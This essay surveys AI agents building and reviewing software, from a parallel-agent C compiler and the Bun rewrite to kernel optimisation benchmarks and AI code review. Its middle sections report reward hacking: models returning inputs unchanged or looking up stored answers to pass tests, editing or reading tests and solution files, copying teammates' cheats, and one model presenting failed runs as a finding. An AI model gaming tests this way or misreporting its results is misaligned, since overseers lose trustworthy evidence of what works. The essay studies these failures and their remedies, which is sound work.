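Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set up a loop with no limit, in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how a script started a new session with the same instructions whenever an agent finished one. The agents chose their own tasks and claimed each by creating a small file, so that two of them wouldn't work on the same problem. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

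Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to files, because long output would have filled the agents' limited working memory. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise a regression, but the samples varied between agents so that together they covered the whole suite.

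This worked until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Compiling it was one huge test instead of hundreds of small ones, so all 16 agents hit the same fault and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved the second group, and the script could narrow it down by moving some of those files to GCC. If one file in 4,000 were at fault, halving the group each time would find it in 12 builds. The agents could then work on separate faults and knew which files to check.

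The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites. It still failed on some other projects, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It could not produce a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that part. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked. Carlini required changes to pass stricter automatic tests before agents could submit them, but the problem persisted. He also tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults but could not.

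In a review for the software company Modular, compiler engineer Chris Lattner found that some of the compiler's design choices seemed meant to pass the tests rather than to solve problems generally. He expected it to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and its public bug list appeared to confirm this.

A later project used the same approach on software that people already relied on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of the model wrote over a million lines in 11 days for roughly $165,000.

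Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check the new version. Sumner says they contain a million assertions (quoted in Willison, 2026). For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output for problems and had Claude correct the loop that produced them. For instance, agents had been undoing each other's work with commands that reset shared files, so he had Claude forbid those commands in the loop's instructions (The Pragmatic Engineer, *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*).

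Both projects had an existing program that could supply the right answers, which is an unusual advantage. A team that builds something new has no GCC or old version of Bun to compare it with. Sumner still did not consider passing tests sufficient. After merging the new code, his team put it through 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing it around the clock.

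## What goes wrong when code is optimised against its own checks?

A repair loop stops at the first program that passes its tests. A search for a faster program can continue from there and keep whichever passing program runs fastest. Such searches have produced real improvements, but they also favour programs that pass the tests while skipping required work, and a longer search has more chances to find one.

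### Keeping the fastest program

Suppose the online shop's route planner takes ten minutes every morning and the shop wants it to take one. An optimisation pipeline starts with a pool that contains only the existing program, then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Software picks one or more of the best programs in the pool and gives them to a language model, which writes a variant.
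2. Software compiles the variant and runs the tests. If any test fails, it discards the variant.
3. It measures how fast the variant runs and ranks it against the others.
4. If the variant ranks high enough, it joins the pool.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and an evaluator, usually written by the user, measuring fitness. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says the ranking can also consider traits such as a program's length, which keeps the pool of programs varied. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among the things AlphaEvolve has improved.

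Anyone can use similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used its system ShinkaEvolve on code its team had written for the ICFP 2025 programming contest. After 320 trials, which cost about $60 in total, the code ran ten times as fast.

Getting the evaluator right can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the unstated constraints needed to steer it towards valid solutions.

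Much of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, small programs that run a calculation in parallel on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark, has 250 tasks in which a model is given code that uses the machine-learning library PyTorch and has to write a faster replacement.

How well models do depends heavily on the measurement method. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, had seven models write five kernels per task and counted the fastest correct one. GPT-5.5's kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch by the usual method, but only 0.88 times as fast, and so slower than PyTorch, by a stricter one. No other model did better by the stricter method.

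Most of that drop came from a fairer comparison, and the rest came from better tests. The usual method leaves off a common PyTorch setting that lets recent Nvidia processors multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, so a kernel could appear to be a major improvement just by using that setting. The average also obscures some real gains, since GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks and a team can keep the old code for the others. The models also received no feedback, so a full pipeline with feedback would probably have done better.

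### A slow program as the oracle

KernelBench gets its expected outputs by running the reference PyTorch code. A slow, simple program like this makes a good test oracle because it gives an answer for any input, so the tests can use as many random inputs as time allows. Whoever writes it can also ignore speed and keep the code short enough for people to check.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks from Nvidia, uses the reference as an executable specification. It measures speed against a separate, faster program, so a slow reference doesn't make every kernel look fast.

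Reference code can still be a poor test of correctness. Zhang and colleagues found that the PyTorch reference code in three KernelBench tasks outputs zero for any input. They excluded these tasks because a kernel that returned zero without calculating anything would match the reference.

Even when the reference is correct, the comparison covers only the inputs that someone tests. KernelBench's standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that simply returned its input. Since the test input contained no negative numbers, the kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran every kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs exposed the most failures.

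Inputs also have a shape, meaning the dimensions of their tables of numbers. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed, because tailoring a kernel to one shape is a legitimate way to make it faster. Lin, Modi and colleagues usually test each kernel on about 16 shapes. Either choice is reasonable if the specification states which shapes the kernel must handle. Otherwise, a kernel that is correct for one model may fail when somebody reuses it in another.

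Rounding causes a different problem. Adding the same decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so a fast kernel rarely matches the reference exactly. Zhang and colleagues accept an output y for a reference value r if

|y − r| ≤ τ + τ·|r|,

with τ = 0.001 at ordinary precision. If r is 2, the output may be off by 0.003. If r is 0.0004, an output of 0 passes. When all the right answers are that small, a kernel can pass by returning nothing but zeros. A much tighter limit would reject correct kernels for harmless rounding. Lin, Modi and colleagues set most of their limits by experiment: they run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the tolerance it needs and add a margin of 25%. They also reject all-zero outputs unless the reference produces them too.

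Timing is the least reliable part of these checks. A processor's speed varies with heat and power, and a second run can be faster because the data is still in nearby memory. Lin, Modi and colleagues fix the clock speed, clear that memory before each run, and average three rounds of 50 runs. Ranking variants by speed increases the effect of the remaining noise. If 100 variants are equally fast and the measurements have a standard deviation of 2%, the top-ranked variant will look about 5% faster than it is, because it had the luckiest measurement. Timing the winner again removes this effect.

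Some measured times are physically impossible, and software can check for that. A kernel can't finish before the processor has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data, so

shortest possible time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second).

For one kernel in SOL-ExecBench, the estimated lower limit on runtime is 0.06 milliseconds. If a candidate appears to take 0.01 milliseconds, something is wrong with the candidate, the timing or the estimate, and Lin, Modi and colleagues send such cases for inspection. The check misses cheats whose measured runtimes stay above the limit.

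### Sakana AI's withdrawn speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a pipeline that turned PyTorch code into kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, and then optimised them. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined the kernels and some of them turned out to be bogus, because the pipeline had bypassed the evaluation.

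Hackster updated its article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, with Sakana's response. The company apologised, said the system could exploit other loopholes in the benchmark, and promised to revise its paper and results. Nikkei Asia reported that Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, now expected an improvement of 10% to 100%. A 100% gain would double the speed, which is still useful but far less than the 10-100× first claimed.

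Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark. KernelBench's makers also revised their tests, and in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* they describe kernels that passed without doing any of the required calculation.

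The original archive of about 30,000 kernels is still in use, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it to compare its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel and moved on to the next fastest if that one had gamed the benchmark.

### What selection does to the error rate

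A search can fill up with wrong programs even when nobody cheats. Suppose a team gives a model 100 tasks. The model solves 60 of them with probability 0.5 per attempt and can never solve the other 40. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do 5% of the wrong ones.

With one attempt per task, the model writes 30 correct programs and 70 incorrect ones. The tests accept all 30 correct programs and, on average, 3.5 of the incorrect ones, so about 90% of the accepted programs are correct (30 / 33.5).

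Now let the model try each task up to ten times and stop at the first pass. Call the chance of success per attempt p and the false-accept rate α. An attempt produces a right program with probability p and a wrong one that passes with probability (1 − p)α. Whenever a task ends in a pass, the program is therefore right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

For the 60 solvable tasks this is 0.5 / 0.525, or 95%, however many attempts the team allows. But a task the model can't solve still ends in a pass with probability

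1 − (1 − α)^k

after k attempts, and every one of those passes is false. With α at 5% and ten attempts, this is 40%, so 16 of the 40 unsolvable tasks produce an accepted program.

| Attempts allowed | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 3.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 44.3 | 6.1 | 88% |
| 5 | 55.8 | 11.8 | 82% |
| 10 | 57.1 | 18.9 | 75% |
| 50 | 57.1 | 39.8 | 59% |

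The first few retries are clearly worthwhile. The sixth to tenth add about one right program and seven wrong ones. By then, most of the tasks still open are ones the model can't solve, so a pass is more likely to be a mistake. A program that passes on the first attempt is right 90% of the time, compared with 47% for one that first passes on the fifth attempt and 3% for one that first passes on the tenth. A team can record the number of attempts with almost no extra work and use it to decide which programs need a closer look.

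The example assumes that each wrong program has an independent 5% chance of passing the tests. Wrong programs would pass less often if the model kept making the same mistake, because the tests would keep catching it, but they could pass more often if the model adapted its code to the failure reports.

Ranking variants by speed increases the risk of returning a wrong one. Suppose an optimisation pipeline produces 100 variants for one task, half of them wrong, and each wrong one again has a 5% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one wrong variant passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If that variant is wrong because it skips part of the work, it will probably also be the fastest, and the pipeline will return it ahead of the 50 correct ones.

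### Code written for the tests

In these calculations, wrong programs pass by luck. A model can also tailor code to the tests so that it passes without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Cases are hard to count because such code can look like code that does the task.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided that problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. In the online shop, this would mean telling a model that orders of 50 euros or more ship free, then adding a test that requires a 5-euro shipping fee on a 60-euro order. No program that follows the description can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats. The models were told to give the description priority, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

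GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks made impossible by one wrong expected value, and 54% of those made impossible by two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of self-contained contest problems with one wrong value. On contest problems with contradictory tests, it passed 92% under looser instructions and 1% under strict ones.

Newer models still cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on ImpossibleBench and measured cheating rates of 78% to 100%. On *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without the test conditions.

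Roth and colleagues' own experiment measured a different behaviour: whether an agent would open a folder containing the solution and the tests if it could find one. They gave the agent 89 command-line tasks and used software to record whether it opened those files. The table shows how often it did, depending on what the instructions contained.

| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Warning of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
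|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

The first column probably overstates the problem, because a note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid anyone to open it. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported at the end that it had read the file and offered to redo the work without it. The second column matters more, because a team can always ask an agent not to cheat but can rarely name a loophole the team hasn't noticed. Asking roughly halved the rate for most models.

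Benchmarks built from old bugs can leak this way by accident, because the fix is already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. In 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, it had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Its score fell sharply once Cursor blocked the project history and most internet access. The AI company Poolside saw a model's score on the same benchmark jump by 20% over a weekend of training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, traced the jump to project history that the benchmark's makers had forgotten to remove, but closing that gap did not end the problem.

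Larger projects leave more room for code that passes its tests without fully working. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 software projects, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while a hidden set tested the same features in combination, as real users would use them. The hidden tests added no requirements beyond the project description. On most projects, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size.

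One run, in which an agent had to write a C compiler, shows how selection and cheating combine. Early on, the agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and this passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software ranked candidates by their results on the visible tests, so it chose the second program.

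Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote for Anthropic scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. It compiled nearly all valid programs correctly but failed to reject many invalid ones. The test suite used during its development contained only valid programs, so the agents had no reason to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

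An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, found that 73.8% of kernel optimisations made the kernel faster in isolation but did not speed up the training of a complete model. The study calls all of these reward hacking, which seems too broad. If a kernel accounts for 1% of the running time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5% overall, so a real improvement may be too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

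### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one of them cheats. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent was given an ImpossibleBench problem with one faulty test, told not to game the tests, and allowed to stop and report the fault.

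Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the word "accepted". Among agents with nothing to copy, cheating rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68 when one sentence stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They had seen code that could pass the faulty test, whether or not it had been rejected.

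Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start, and no submission carried a label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends strongly on the task.

The 94% figure does not apply to ordinary work, because every correct program failed a test in these experiments, so an agent could only cheat, fail or report the fault. In most of the experiments, Vaid had also planted the first cheat. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Still, agents in real projects do meet faulty tests, and they can see previously accepted work in a shared codebase.

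### Evidence on the remedies

Hiding the tests has the best support. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero. The models' scores on the normal tasks also fell, presumably because tests often contain details that the description leaves out. A team can avoid much of that drop by showing the model some tests and keeping others for a final check. In the example with 100 tasks and ten attempts, suppose a second, hidden suite also misses 5% of wrong programs, independently of the first. It would let through about one of the 18.9 wrong programs and raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 75% to 98%. Two real suites would miss some of the same wrong programs, so the gain would be smaller.

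Hidden test results have to be kept from the model, because after a few rounds of reports on which tests its code fails, the hidden suite works no better than a visible one. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model can use such reports to adjust its code to those tests without fixing the fault.

The team could instead use fresh tests for each attempt, which defeats a program that has stored the answers to the old ones. Lin, Modi and colleagues run every kernel on several sets of random inputs partly for this reason, but they don't report how much it helps by itself. However, fresh tests can miss a fault that a fixed suite would catch. If the shop's function is wrong only at exactly 50.00 euros, a fixed suite that includes 50.00 rejects it every time. With new random totals for each attempt, the same function passes the first time they all miss 50.00. It makes sense to use both kinds of test,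 and to keep every input that has exposed a fault.

Making the tests read-only takes little effort and does not hurt honest work. In ImpossibleBench it helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing the tests. It helped less with OpenAI's models, which cheated more in other ways. Protection must also cover the project history, the timing software and anything else that could reveal or alter the result. Lin, Modi and colleagues flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions for reward hacking, and many of those interfered with the timing rather than the tests.

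The evidence for having different authors write the code and the tests is mostly indirect. Having another model write the tests from the description alone keeps faulty code from influencing them, but the two models may still misread the description in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tried a related separation. After their stricter tests, four kernels still exploited knowledge of the test inputs, so they removed the inputs from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. The exploits disappeared. Four cases is a small sample, but removing the inputs takes away nothing the models need if the description is complete.

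Both the arithmetic and the measurements support limiting attempts. Allowing several submissions in ImpossibleBench raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success rose from 80% to 83%. In the kernel experiments by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, more kernels improved in isolation than improved real training, and the gap was 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and 57.8 after a hundred. Neither result supports a universal limit. A team could instead stop when the visible score keeps rising but the score on a hidden suite does not.

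Letting a model end a task by flagging it for a person may reduce cheating more than a limit does. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The loss on normal tasks was small, though a person then has to review the flagged ones. In teams of agents, it also matters when the system labels code as accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, after a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system label code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

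Asking a model to criticise its own work is less dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, having agents review their progress after each apparent improvement lowered the rate of false gains on kernels from 79% to 59%, but raised it from 44% to 65% on a set of algorithm problems.

More visible tests do not always help either. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points.

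## How much can AI reviewers take over from human reviewers?

A test can only catch a fault that a person or model thought to test for, but a reviewer who reads the code change may notice others. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the change and comments on it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's report that its AI reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the site now involve an agent.

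### From the change to a comment

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the added and removed lines, perhaps with a few lines around them. This is fast but leaves out much of the context. Suppose the online shop's new line waives the shipping fee if `total > 50`, and the description says "orders over 50 euros ship free". The reviewer would see no problem, because the code matches the description. A reviewer with access to the whole repository could search for other mentions of free shipping and find a help page that promises it "from 50 euros". If it can also run code, it can try an order of exactly 50.00 euros and report that the customer pays 5 euros for shipping.

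*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested several ways of using AI to review code. When given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When given access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

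The AI reviewer then has to decide which findings to post. In Anthropic's system, released on 9 March 2026, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The developer sees one summary and a comment at each bug. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), large changes get more agents than small ones, and a person still has to approve every change.

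### Why fewer comments can be better

Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy:

precision = correct comments / all comments

recall = faults found / all faults in the change.

If a change has four faults and a reviewer writes five comments, three of which each identify a different fault, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. A reviewer told to report every possible problem will usually have higher recall and lower precision. *CR-Bench* (2026) reports that engineers who used such tools found that noisy comments hindered their work, which discouraged adoption.

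Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as a formula. If P is the probability that the comment is correct, S what a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the extra damage from a false alarm, the expected value is

P · S − V − (1 − P) · F.

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes in lost concentration. A comment reporting a bug is then worth posting if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If the comment is about a typo and fixing it saves only 3 minutes, posting it loses 2 minutes even when it is certainly correct.

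The damage from false alarms is hard to estimate because it includes lost trust. If a reviewer finds 60% of faults but developers are so tired of it that they read only half its comments, they learn of about 30% of the faults. They would learn of about 40% from a reviewer that finds 45% of faults if they read 90% of its comments. For this reason, OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. It favors recall in the automatic checks it uses to train models, where a false alarm takes up nobody's attention.

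### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change inside it. OpenAI's developers respond to 52.7% of its comments by editing the code, and over 80% of reactions to them are positive. An edit doesn't prove that the comment was right, because developers often have an agent make the edit, which can be easier than working out whether it is needed. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, but they give no figure.

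At Anthropic, 16% of changes received substantive review comments before the company introduced its AI review system, and 54% do now. The system finds problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. In one case it flagged a routine-looking one-line edit that would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem themselves.

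Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share is probably higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so reviewing 1,000 changes a month would cost a company $15,000 to $25,000 a month.

Both companies sell these tools, and neither account gives the share of faults in the code that its reviewer finds. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in real code, so independent researchers measure recall on faults that people have already found.

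### How many known faults AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged. They had missed the other half, and the researchers traced each one back to the change that introduced it. An agent then reviewed that change in a copy of the project from the time, without being told that it contained a bug. Three language models judged whether any of the agent's comments described the bug.

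*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead tests whether tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review find the issues that human reviewers raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs from SWE-bench to their origins and tested eight agents and Google's Gemini Code Assist on 584 changes. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs.

| Test | Faults to find | Share found |
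|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, March 2026 | Issues raised by human reviewers | about 40% |
| Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | Bugs found before or after merging | 71.9% (best agent) |
| Pereira and colleagues, November 2026 | Bugs found after merging | about 33% (best agents) |

The choice of model could account for much of the difference. Yang and colleagues measured recall on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, counting only each agent's first five comments. Recall was 36% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64% for Claude Opus 5. Over both kinds of bug, the best result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so a benchmark result for AI reviewers can be out of date within months.

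The 71.9% does not measure precision. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others may have been valuable or wrong. A developer who read only the first comment would have learned of 42% of the bugs. Osmani cites another benchmark from early 2026, in which CodeRabbit, a widely used tool, had a precision of about 49%. Such figures can be too low, because some benchmarks penalise a correct comment if no human reviewer had made the same point.

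Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. People had caught half, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The 50% for people is a poor measure of how good human reviewers are, because it results from how the researchers assembled the benchmark and leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The 64.2% is more informative, because it is evidence that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that people missed.

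Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent 75% of their steps reading and searching, and 8% running code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. If an agent misread the manager's sentence and wrote both the shop's help page and the change description from that misreading, a reviewer with access to the whole repository would only find more text that agrees with the fault.

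Agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Recall fell by up to 25.5% (apparently percentage points) on 800 further tasks from two private repositories at one large company. Only 23% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes in training. A team with a large private codebase should therefore expect lower recall than the headline figure.

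Human reviewers did relatively better on code that would be hard to maintain, while agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability problems. An AI reviewer is also unlikely to notice a requirement that nobody wrote down, a limitation Osmani expects to remain for some time.

### Does AI review make it easier to keep up?

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. Most respondents liked AI review. Among those who answered the questions about its effects, 78% said the quality of their reviews had improved with AI and 4% said it had declined, while 68% said they had become faster and 11% slower. Yet 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI started writing code,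 and 22% said easier.

Newman and colleagues found that none of four measures of exposure to AI review was associated with less difficulty, though one might expect such an association if AI review solved that problem. The measures were whether respondents had used AI for review, how often they used it, whether they had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16).

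This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because people with more to review also have more reason to use it. Suppose 100 busy reviewers and 100 others rate their difficulty from 1 to 5, and AI review lowers everyone's rating by half a point. If 80 of the busy reviewers use it but only 20 of the others, the averages come out as follows:

| | Without AI review | With AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Busy reviewers | 4.5 (20 people) | 4.0 (80 people) |
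| Other reviewers | 2.0 (80 people) | 1.5 (20 people) |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 |

In the table, AI review helps every person, but its users still report more difficulty on average because people who already found reviewing hard were more likely to use it. The averages could also look the same if AI review made the work harder, for example because its comments take time to check. The interviews favour the first explanation. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews could take up eight hours a day. But the company had few people to compare users of AI review with, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review and only 1% had no experience of it at all.

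Randomly assigning AI review to some developers would avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Those results may not hold for current models, but they fit with how teams work. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents to the LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which CodeRabbit sponsored, said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. If people still read every change and also check the AI's comments, AI review can save time only by helping them read faster.

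Developers still have reasons to read the code themselves. In the study by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One interviewee said that some AI comments made no sense but looked plausible, so people changed the code and introduced problems.

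Reviewers' work has changed more clearly in kind than in amount. Of the respondents, 71% said their reviews now focus more on design and intent, partly because AI deals with smaller faults first. But 62% said reviewing feels less like a chance to mentor the code's author, so some mentoring may be lost even where AI finds the bugs.

Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated it especially helpful for authors to review their own changes, with or without AI, before sending them to a colleague. This moves work from the reviewer to the author. The survey measured only whether developers found the practice helpful, not whether it reduced faults or waiting times.

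### When a model reviews its own code

In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells separate review tools has an interest in making this look worrying, and the survey question doesn't distinguish between an agent rereading its work in the same session and the same model reviewing it in a new one. There are still good reasons to be cautious about letting agents review their own code.

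Programs written separately by one model often share a mistake, and a reviewer based on that model may share it too. Models can also rate their own work too highly. The blogger Olsen describes a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who compared the scores of nine models with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically gave higher scores to their own answers. Without the human scores for comparison, this could have simply meant that their answers were better.

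Newer models can still misjudge their own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Although this was a research task, a model that made the same kind of mistake in code review could approve its own faulty code.

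OpenAI has more direct evidence, because the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Developers edited the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for changes by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in the model's code than in human code, and that share fell faster for the model's code when the reviewer had less computing time. Trębacz and colleagues still consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

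Something other than self-review may explain the gap. The model's code may contain subtler bugs, or the people who submit it may take comments less seriously. One could find out by having OpenAI's model and another model each review code written by both. If both found fewer bugs in the code from OpenAI's model, the code would be the likely cause. If only OpenAI's model did, the likely cause would be self-review.

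The main argument for self-review is that finding a fault can be easier than writing correct code. A model writing the shipping function has to get every case right, but a reviewer can reject it after finding one order with the wrong fee. OpenAI found that an AI reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues using a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code. The test used only issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it may over-represent faults that models find easily.

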